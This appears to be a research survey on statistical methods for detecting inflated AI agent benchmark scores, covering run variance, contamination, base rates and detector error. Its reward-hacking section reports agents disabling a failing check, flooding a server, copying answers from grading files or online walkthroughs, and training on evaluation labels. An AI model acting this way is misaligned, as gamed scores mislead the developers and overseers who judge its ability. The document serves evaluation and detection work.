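# Statistical tests for suspicious score gains in AI agent benchmarks

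## What makes a score gain suspicious, and how a test can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and use the scores when announcing models or deciding whether to release them. Scores can climb very fast. In eight months, leading models went from solving 23.3% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, to 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The same audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

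A sharp rise in scores may mean that agents have become better at the work. It can also come from luck, a change in the testing software, answers that leaked into training, or an agent that found a way around the task. Researchers have several checks for telling these apart, but each sometimes flags a legitimate result and sometimes misses a bad one. Even the simple checks are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

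### From a bug report to a score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 coding tasks in *SWE-bench* from real bug reports and feature requests, each paired with the fix that the project's maintainers accepted. OpenAI later worked with software engineers to select 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified. One of the 500, django__django-11099, is a report that Django, a Python web framework, accepts usernames ending in a newline. This happens because the pattern that checks usernames ends in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a text but also just before a final newline. The official fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

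The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It reads and edits files, then submits its changes as a patch. The harness (the software that gives an agent its tasks and tools, runs it and scores the result) applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and pass on the repaired code. For this task, such a test would give the checker a name with a trailing newline and expect the checker to reject it. Tests in the second group already passed on the old code and are there to check that the patch doesn't break anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Its score is the percentage of tasks solved, and each task in SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points. Under SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a task stays in the total even if it fails because of a problem in the test environment,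 such as a browser that never started.

The score doesn't show how the agent reached its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of this Django task, reproduced details of the bug report and the official fix word for word. An agent could pass the task by understanding the pattern or by remembering the answer, and the patch would look the same.

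### Five explanations of a gain

Most readers assume that a score gain means the agent has become better at the kind of work being tested, in which case the improvement should carry over to new tasks of the same kind. The gain could also be due to chance, because the same agent gives different answers on different runs and its score varies even when nothing else changes.

A changed harness can move the score much further. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models under the standard harness. Many of the paper's cases come from leaderboards and companies' own reports, which may favour striking results.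 The harness seems to have less effect on whether a model cheats. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a trial with shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, moving to a shared harness raised one model's cheating rate by 4.7 points and lowered another's by 4.2, but neither change was statistically significant.

Contamination is exposure to benchmark questions or answers during training that raises the score without a matching rise in ability. SWE-bench draws on public code that many model developers also use as training data. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task text did not explicitly specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

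Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, faced with a bug in which an internal check failed, switched the check off. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. Answer lookup, which NIST calls "solution contamination", is a form of reward hacking in which the agent finds the known solution while the task is running. For example, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and copied out the secret string. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), agents could look up answers in all four agent benchmarks that the developer used, through version history in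 the task files or through web search. Answer lookup differs from contamination in training because an agent can look up answers even to a benchmark released after the model.

Researchers define reward hacking differently. NIST's *Background* defines it by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts attempts, including those that the agent reverted or the system blocked, if the commands themselves show the purpose. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the score rose as a result. Under that definition, an agent that opens a hidden answer file and then ignores it has acted suspiciously, but its score is still valid. A wrong patch can also pass without any cheating. In *Are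 "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), additional machine-written tests showed that 29.6% of the patches that had passed behaved differently from the official fix, though a difference is not always an error.

The available checks each separate some of the five explanations and leave others mixed together.

| Check | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
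| Repeated runs | Chance from all the rest | Ability, harness, contamination, hacking |
| Comparison with the score expected from similar tasks | Gains that carry over from gains that do not | Why a gain stays on one benchmark; a narrow but real skill would do so too |
| Memorisation tests | Contamination from no exposure | Whether the exposure raised the score |
| Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while working | General solutions from those fitted to visible tests | Correct answers that the agent remembered or looked up |
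| Other measures of quality | Better work from a better score alone | The cause of the mismatch |
| Reruns with shortcuts closed | Answer lookup and tampering from the rest | Contamination, which stays in the model |

### What a p-value rules out

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that nothing of interest has happened, stated precisely enough to predict what scores to expect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that assumption holds. Suppose an old agent solves 60% of tasks and a new one solves 330 out of 500, or 66%. The null hypothesis might be that the new agent still has a 60% chance on each task, independently of the others. In that case, the new agent would solve 330 or more tasks in about one of every 300 runs, so the p-value is roughly 0.003.

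That small number is evidence only against the assumption that the chance of success is still 60%. A better agent, a new harness, leaked answers or a disabled check could each have changed that chance and produced the same 330. Rejecting the assumption therefore establishes neither cheating nor progress. A test of another null hypothesis, for example that the score matches the agent's results on similar tasks, would narrow the possible explanations differently, but it too could reject only the hypothesis it tests.

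A check that gives a verdict has two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest results it flags, and the miss rate is the share of contaminated or hacked results it fails to flag. Many detectors give a degree of suspicion instead, and the user has to choose the threshold for flagging a result. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. AUROC summarises such a detector across all thresholds, as the chance that it ranks a random contaminated or hacked result as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

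Two detectors with the same AUROC can have different false-positive rates. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast both reached an AUROC of 96.0%. At the same threshold, Gemini flagged 2.2% of the honest transcripts and Grok flagged 9.4%, although Grok judged a somewhat smaller set.

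### How the base rate changes the worth of a flag

Suppose 10 of 100 reported gains come from hacking, and a test catches 90% of hacked gains but also flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 9 hacked gains and 4.5 of the 90 honest ones, so about two thirds of its flags will be correct.

Now let only 1 gain in 100 be hacked. The same test flags 0.9 hacked gains and 4.95 honest ones on average, and only 15% of its flags are right. The test has not changed. The base rate has, meaning the share of all results that are contaminated or hacked before anyone applies a test. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, give the general formula, with π for the base rate:

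share of flags that are right = π × (1 − miss rate) / [π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

They also measured the effect on real financial data. One detector of market-moving announcements, applied to three sets of dates, was right 100%, 91% and 18% of the time, because true events made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates. Anyone who had validated it on only the first two sets would have expected it to be right about 95% of the time on the third.

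Published rates of cheating by agents vary enough to give very different results for the test in the example, with its 90% and 5%. Hamin and Edelman (*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*) found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of CAISI's logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and they treat these figures as lower bounds. Thaman (*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 2026) built tasks with tempting shortcuts and measured rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Shao and colleagues report exposures and reward hacking in 67.0% of transcripts on one science benchmark.

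| Base rate | Source of the rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Code lookup on SWE-bench Verified, Hamin and Edelman | 2% |
| 4.8% | Crashed servers on a security benchmark, Hamin and Edelman | 48% |
| 13.9% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Thaman | 74% |
| 67.0% | Frontier Science transcripts, Shao and colleagues | 97% |

These rates all describe single attempts at tasks, and none is the base rate of hacking among reported gains. Gains that an auditor picks out because they already look odd probably involve hacking more often than average. A flag on one of them is therefore more likely to be correct, but nobody can say how much more likely without measuring it.

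A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when the base rate is low. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector of attacker-controlled agents had an AUROC of 87.9% but produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one at a base rate of 2%. A very low false-alarm rate helps. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass. At a base rate of 0.1%, nearly half of its interventions are correct.

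The error rates are estimates, often from small samples. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, found 3 wrong flags and no missed hacks, and reports a false-positive rate of 6%. That 6% is the share of flags that were wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that are flagged, and is probably much lower. Finding no hacks in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with hacking in up to about 6% of all unflagged runs. If the detector flags 5% of all runs, it could therefore still be missing more than half of the hacks.

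### Combining two checks

At the base rate of 1%, 100 of 10,000 gains are hacked. A reviewer who reads the transcripts, with the error rates above, flags 90 hacked gains and 495 honest ones. An auditor then runs hidden tests, with the same error rates, on the flagged gains. If the hidden tests' mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, the tests flag 81 of the 90 and about 25 of the 495, so 77% of the double flags are right. Multiplying the odds gives the same result. A flag is 18 times as likely for a hacked gain as for an honest one (90% divided by 5%), so two flags raise the odds of hacking by a factor of 18 × 18, from 1:99 to 324:99.

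Suppose instead that the auditor hires another reviewer to read the same transcripts. Some honest agents work in ways that look odd to both reviewers, so the new reviewer flags 300 of the 495 honest gains again. The new reviewer's false-alarm rate over all honest gains can still be 5%. But both reviewers flag 81 hacked gains and 300 honest ones, so only 21% of the gains flagged twice are hacked, slightly better than the 15% from one reviewer.

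Clean results from two checks are also less reassuring when both checks tend to miss the same hacked gains. If each check misses 10% of hacked gains, both will miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Contamination is a plausible cause of shared misses, because a patch the agent remembered can look just like one it reasoned out in the transcript.

Actual audits run this risk. The system in NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) gives one transcript and one set of instructions to three language models and combines their scores, which reduces the effect of errors made by a single model but not of errors the models share. Quan and colleagues found that, among detectors they could compare on all sources, the four strongest were each 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use transcripts than elsewhere,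 and caught a much smaller share of the hacks there. These collections differ from the others in many ways, and weakness on the same collection does not prove that the detectors miss the same transcripts, but it is a reason not to assume by default that their errors are independent.

### Submissions, runs and models

A flag can apply to a single submission, a run over a whole benchmark, or a model, and the same evidence gives different figures for each. In CAISI's logs, NIST found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code fitted to the tests, while four other models had done so in none. This affected 0.2% of all submissions and one of the five models. Those passes account for at most 1 percentage point of o4-mini's score on the run, far too little to explain a ten-point gain.

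Error rates also depend on whether the auditor is judging single submissions or whole runs. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest submissions and its errors are independent, an auditor who condemns any run with a flagged submission would condemn over 99% of honest 500-task runs. Requiring more flags lowers that figure, but the right number of flags depends on how the errors cluster, which tests on separate submissions do not measure.

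Judging a model rather than a single run also requires considering the harness, because it can affect whether the model cheats. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 copied the answers from a grading file in its workspace, but did the work itself once it could no longer access the file. Contamination stays with the model under every harness, though it may affect only some of a benchmark's tasks. The 2.2% false-alarm rate that Quan and colleagues measured for Gemini applies to single transcripts, so it can't be used to calculate how often an audit would wrongly conclude that a model cheats.

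## How much agent scores vary by chance

An agent's score varies between identical runs because language models pick each word partly at random, and in a long task one different word can lead to a different search, file and patch. Anyone who suspects that contamination or reward hacking caused a gain first needs to know how large a gain this randomness alone can produce.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agent scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses at two settings, with ten full runs for each of the twelve combinations. Depending on the combination, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in the R2E-Gym harness, but a developer who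 ran it only once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%.

The experiments varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word and so repeat itself exactly, but rounding errors and the way servers process requests in batches still cause small differences. In two such runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B produced 93 identical tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "Let me search" run looked inside only one file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Standard deviations at temperature 0 ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, no smaller than at the usual settings.

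These figures are rough. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly lie between 1.0 and 2.7.

A composite score can hide how much an agent's results vary between runs. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of one agent on 32 coding scenarios. The agent's quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. The index is the mean of six measures. Five are grades from an LLM judge (a language model that assesses the agent's work), and the sixth is the share of scenarios that pass automatic checks. But sixteen scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. If the scenarios vary independently, those results imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate alone.

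*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts whether flights will be late, and the final program was scored by its AUROC on a million flights that no agent had seen. Six pairings of agent and model had 52 runs each. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 1.07 points, more than the 0.95 points between the best and worst pairings' averages. In comparisons of two pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

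### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has one of σ√(2/n). The usual test calls a difference real when it is more than 1.96 times that last figure, which wrongly separates two equal agents in 5% of comparisons. To detect a true gap of δ in 80% of comparisons, the gap has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

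n = 2 × [z(α/2) + z(β)]² × σ² / δ²

where α is the 5% risk of a wrong call, β is the 20% risk of missing a real gap, and the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Bjarnason and colleagues used their median standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a 2-point gap, the formula gives 2 × 2.80² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Halving the gap to 1 point quadruples the requirement, to 36 runs. The formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. An evaluator who has to estimate it from the same runs needs about 10 runs for the 2-point gap.

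Smaller benchmarks need more runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested methods by which an agent improves itself, rewriting its own instructions, memory or harness while the model stays the same. Such a method produces a different agent each time it runs, so its score varies both because one finished agent scores differently from test to test and because the finished agents differ in quality. The paper replaced σ² in the formula with the sum of these two variances. It also surveyed 171 results from nine papers on such methods, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of its variance.

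| Benchmark | Test tasks | Runs to detect 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 281 | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 148 | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 67 | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 53 | 181 | 23 | 6 |

If each method were run only once, as was common in those papers, the best of four methods would rank first on Terminal-Bench only 33% of the time, compared with 25% if the top method were picked at random.

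Each of the 23 runs on Terminal-Bench is a complete round of self-improvement followed by one test, so the scores also reflect differences in quality between the resulting agents. Rerunning a fixed agent removes those differences. The remaining standard deviation on Terminal-Bench was typically 3.5 to 4.0 points, so detecting the same 3.4-point gap would take 17 to 22 runs. Most of that noise comes from the small number of tasks. The 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found on 500 tasks would become about 4.6 points on 53 tasks of the same kind.

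### Variation from the choice of tasks

Reruns can't remove all of the luck in a score. A benchmark's tasks are a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have chosen, and another sample might have suited the agent better or worse. For an agent that attempts each of N randomly chosen tasks once and solves a share p of them, the standard error of the pass rate is

√[p(1 − p) / N]

At 60% on 500 tasks this is 2.2 points, more than any of the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The formula covers the choice of tasks as well as the variation between runs, whereas all of their runs used the same 500 tasks. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i, the squared standard error splits into two parts:

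p(1 − p) / N = [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / N + [variance of pᵢ between tasks] / N

An agent's score can vary by chance between runs and with the choice of tasks. An agent that always solved the same 300 tasks in a 500-task benchmark and never the other 200 would score exactly 60% on every run, but its score on a new sample of 500 tasks would still have a standard error of 2.2 points.

Real agents fall in between. Devstral-2, the strongest model in the SWE-bench runs, averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. The full standard error at that score is 2.15 points. Because the squares of the two components add, the choice of tasks accounts for about 1.85 points. Averaging ten runs would cut the 1.1 to about 0.35, but reducing the 1.85 would require more tasks.

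A claim that an agent scores higher on SWE-bench Verified only has to account for variation between runs, but a claim that it fixes bugs better in general also has to account for the choice of tasks. When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of the variation due to task choice cancels out in the difference between their scores, so paired comparisons can detect smaller differences. Both formulas treat the tasks as independent, but bugs from the same software project are often alike, so the true uncertainty about new projects is probably larger.

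### A rise from 44% to 64%

Suppose a developer reports that its old agent solved 44% of a 731-task benchmark and its new one solves 64%, or 468 tasks instead of 322. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and their difference has a standard error of about 2.6, so the 20-point gap is nearly eight standard errors. If the two agents were equally good, a gap that large would turn up less than once in a trillion comparisons. Similarity among the tasks could make the true standard errors larger, but the gap would stay significant unless the 731 tasks carried no more information than about 46 independent ones.

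So one run of each agent is enough to rule out chance here. More runs would not help find the cause, because a leaked answer in the model or a gap in the test environment is present in every run.

In the repeated-run studies, several large score differences occurred without a change of model. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other. DeepSWE-preview's average rose from 20.4% to 31.4% when Bjarnason and colleagues raised its temperature from 0 to 1. Chance can't explain either gap, since each figure is an average of ten runs.

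A grading error can also inflate a score gain. Zeng and colleagues found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 35.3% to 73.7% on SpreadsheetBench after self-improvement, averaged over 16 tests. The grading program read spreadsheet formulas without calculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. When the researchers simply told the original agent to write computed values instead of formulas, it scored 75.2%. After they fixed the grader, the original agent scored 69.4% and the improved one 75.3%, which reduced the gain from about 38 points to about 6.

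### Reporting the best run

The calculations so far assume that the developer chooses which run to report without looking at the scores. A developer who makes several runs and reports the highest score will, on average, overstate the agent's average score. If scores are normally distributed, the expected maximum is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for three runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

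| Runs made, best one reported | Expected inflation on SWE-bench Verified (standard deviation 1.5 points) | On Terminal-Bench (standard deviation 4.0 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points | 10.0 points |

The measured runs roughly follow this pattern. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, the best of ten runs was 2.5 points above the average, compared with the 2.2 points predicted by the formula. On Terminal-Bench, picking the best of three runs is enough to produce the entire 3.4-point lead reported in a typical self-improvement result. But picking the best run would not explain a 20-point rise. Even with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the expected best of a million runs is less than 9 points above the average.

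Selection can also happen unintentionally inside a method. Many self-improvement methods test each new version of the agent once and keep it if it scores higher. Zeng and colleagues followed sixteen such processes on Terminal-Bench, in which the recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they retested every version eight times per task on the same tasks, the gains ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points, because each round had kept versions that scored well by chance.

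Choosing the best attempt separately for each task inflates a score much more. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five. For Devstral-2 in the same harness at temperature 0, the difference was 24.9 points. Someone comparing an old single-attempt score with a new pass@5 score could therefore see a 20-point rise with no change in the agent. Pass@5 is a legitimate measure of what an agent can do given retries and a reliable way to recognise success, as long as the report says which measure it uses.

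Keeping the best of several attempts can help when an attempt produces something lasting, such as the program in the flight-delay task. The finished program stays as good as it was, and scoring it on a million flights adds only about 0.05 points of noise. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated a user who makes three attempts, discards any that break the rules and picks the one that scores best on a separate set of flights. The chosen program typically scored 0.81 points higher than a single attempt on the unseen flights, but only 0.22 points higher on flights from the following year. The user gets a better program, but its score is still a poor estimate of how well the agent will do on its next attempt.

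Picking the top score also makes the reported run more likely to be a hacked one. Ten of the 312 runs in the main flight-delay experiment broke the task's data rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs overall. A run drawn at random has a 3% chance of being one of the ten. If someone draws ten runs and reports the best, the chance that it broke the rules is at least 20%.

### Whether variance can reveal hacking

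An exploit that always works should make scores vary less between runs. In the formula above, each task contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance between runs, which is largest when the agent solves the task half the time and zero when it always succeeds. An agent that finds the official fix in a project's version history might pass a hard task on every run, while an agent that has to work out the fix itself would sometimes fail. So an unusually steady score on hard tasks could look suspicious.

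Variation has to shrink as a score approaches 100%, so greater skill can reduce it just as a shortcut can. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, one self-improvement method raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 66.8% to 97.1%, and the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same agent fell from 3.7 points to 1.5. Zeng and colleagues looked for a shortcut in that benchmark's scoring and found none.

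Exploits that appear only in some runs instead increase the variance of scores. If a shortcut adds d points to the score in a share q of runs, it adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance. For example, if an agent's scores without the shortcut have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the shortcut adds 10 points, using it in one run in twenty raises the standard deviation to 2.6, and using it in half of the runs raises it to 5.2. Using it in every run leaves the standard deviation at 1.5.

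The formula also applies to an honest idea that an agent finds in only some runs. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4% on average. On PFDelta, a benchmark on power flow in electrical grids, it cut the error by 64.4%, mainly by training the model directly on a form of the error measure used in the evaluation and by adjusting the weights and the learning schedule. A separate auditing agent found no misconduct in any run. An improvement like this depends on whether the agent thinks of it. Zhong and colleagues warn that long runs vary too much to rank agents by their averages. If an agent found the idea in only half of its runs, its scores would be as spread out as those of an agent that cheated half the time.

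Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka come closest to measuring honest and hacked runs separately. Of their ten rule-breaking runs, five trained on labelled flights meant only for evaluation and five computed features from the batch of flights being scored. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 1.33 points with these runs and 1.07 without them. Occasional rule-breaking increased the variation, but an auditor with ten runs could hardly have noticed, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

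The paper gives no standard deviation for the rule-breaking runs alone. The five that trained on evaluation labels scored between 78.6% and 82.9%, and the other five between 71.2% and 80.4%, while five honest runs of one pairing would typically span about 2.5 points. These ranges suggest that the rule-breaking runs were not especially consistent, but the ten runs come from several pairings, which adds variation, and are too few to show how hacked runs behave in general. The extra labelled data may also have made some programs better at predicting delays, so the high scores were not necessarily false.

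Individual outliers were more informative than the overall spread. Four of the runs that trained on evaluation labels came from the same pairing, and each scored at least four standard deviations above that pairing's honest average. A cutoff just above the best honest score would have caught seven of the ten rule-breaking runs without a false alarm, but the auditor could only have known where to set it in hindsight. The other three broke the rules without scoring exceptionally high. The researchers also published a simpler screen that flags a run if its best score on the flights available to the agent is more than 3 points above its score on the unseen flights. Because this screen would have excluded two honest runs and missed two that trained on evaluation labels, the researchers relied on tracing and reading the code instead.

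Looking for outliers works only if most runs are free of cheating. If an agent uses the same exploit every time, its runs all look alike, so the auditor needs to compare them with something other than the agent's own runs.

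## Comparing a score with the score expected from similar tasks

An auditor can check whether an agent's score gain also appears on a reference benchmark, a second set of similar tasks whose answers the agent can't have learned in training.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers wrote GSM1k, a close imitation of the popular maths benchmark GSM8K, and tested models on both. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. The paper divides each gap by its standard error:

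z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the score on both sets combined. Yi-6B-Chat's z is 4.1, and chance would produce a z that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The paper calls the test two-tailed, so it should count gaps in both directions, but the printed p-values match a one-tailed test. For example, the printed p-value for gemma-7b's gap of 4.3 points is 1.4%, but the two-tailed value is 2.8%.

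The null hypothesis is that the model has the same chance of success on both sets. Leaked answers would make this false, but so would a slightly harder new set.

### Before and after the training cutoff

Writing new tasks takes a lot of work, so many researchers compare scores on existing tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest data it learned from. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) did this with agents that rerun the analyses in published papers. Claude Code succeeded on 93.3% of tasks from papers published before its cutoff and 96.2% from later ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 62.9% and 62.5%. These results are evidence against contamination but not against answer lookup.

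Older and newer tasks can also differ in difficulty, so *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, compares tasks within three levels of difficulty. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 out of 100 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on easy tasks from after it. On medium and hard tasks, it scored higher on those from after the cutoff. But splitting 40 tasks into six groups leaves very few in each. If the error figures in the paper are standard errors, the 22.5-point drop on easy tasks has a standard error of about 23 points, so the comparison could have missed a large effect.

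*SWE-rebench* (2025) automatically collects recent Python bug fixes from GitHub and runs every model five times in the same harness. GPT-4.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% of those from March and April, the only noticeable drop among the models tested. This 4.4-point drop could easily be due to chance. The published percentages imply that the two periods contained 117 and 105 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points when it includes the variation from the choice of tasks. The drop is more than three standard errors only if the standard error reflects just the variation between runs.

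### Why a raw gap misleads

Researchers find much larger gaps when they compare SWE-bench Verified with newly collected tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues from January 2024 or later. The OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best combination on the full set, solved 19.25% of the new tasks, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same setup.

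Contamination could explain part of that 24-point gap, but so could a difference in task difficulty. On SWE-bench-Live, the agent solved 48% of tasks whose official fix changed fewer than five lines in one file. It solved fewer than 10% of those whose fix touched at least three files or more than a hundred lines. Suppose an agent solves 48% of tasks with small fixes and 10% of tasks with large ones. It would score about 42% on a benchmark where 85% of the fixes are small and about 20% on one where 25% are, even if it had seen none of the answers.

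The benchmarks were also screened differently. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers reviewed 1,699 problems for that benchmark to remove those with unclear descriptions or tests that reject correct fixes. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench rely on automated checks, and *SWE-rebench* warns that some of its tasks may be impossible to solve from the description alone. Such tasks lower every model's score.

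In SWE-bench-Live, 216 tasks come from eight projects that are also in the original SWE-bench. The agent solved 22.96% of these tasks and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects are smaller and should be easier. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* cites this as evidence that agents are overfitted to the SWE-bench projects. But the 4-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The agent's success rate also showed no clear trend with the age of the issue.

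*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) also treats unusually high performance on one benchmark as a sign of memorisation. Given only the issue text, models named the file containing the bug in up to 76% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of cases from projects outside SWE-bench. But file names may be easier to guess in some projects than in others, which could also explain the gap.

The SWE-rebench comparison covers several models, so it gives some idea of how much harder the new tasks are.

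| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 release | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 release | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

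Every model scored lower on the new tasks, as would happen if those tasks were harder. The two DeepSeek releases are more interesting because the newer one scored 4.5 points higher than the older one on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. A proportional gain on the new tasks would have been about 3 points. The shortfall is roughly two standard errors of run-to-run variation, so its statistical significance is borderline even before accounting for the uncertainty added by the choice of tasks.

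Scores on fresh tasks have since risen a great deal. The highest score in the March–April 2025 set was GPT-4.1's 26.7%. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, a second-hand summary of the February 2026 results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 65.3% on 57 new tasks. The tasks were new each time, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of that rise, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. A monthly set is too small to rank the leading models. The top six were within 4.4 points of each other, and a single run at 65.3% on 57 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points.

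### Estimating the expected score

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) formalizes this comparison. The test uses other models to measure the difference in difficulty between the original benchmark and a reference benchmark, then checks whether the suspect model scores higher on the original than expected from its score on the reference.

The auditor first runs a group of reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from established developers, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.

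The next step is to draw a difficulty-correction curve. The auditor ranks the reference models' scores separately on each benchmark and pairs the scores by rank, the highest with the highest and so on down. If the fifth-highest score is 60% on the reference benchmark and 37% on the original, the pair becomes a point at (60, 37). The two scores may come from different models. In symbols, the curve is

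H(s) = F⁻¹(F_ref(s))

where F_ref(s) is the share of reference models that score s or lower on the reference benchmark, and F⁻¹ turns that share back into a score on the original. A smoothing spline, a flexible curve with a penalty for sharp bends, connects the points.

The curve converts the suspect model's score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original. The estimated excess is the observed score minus the expected one:

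δ̂ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

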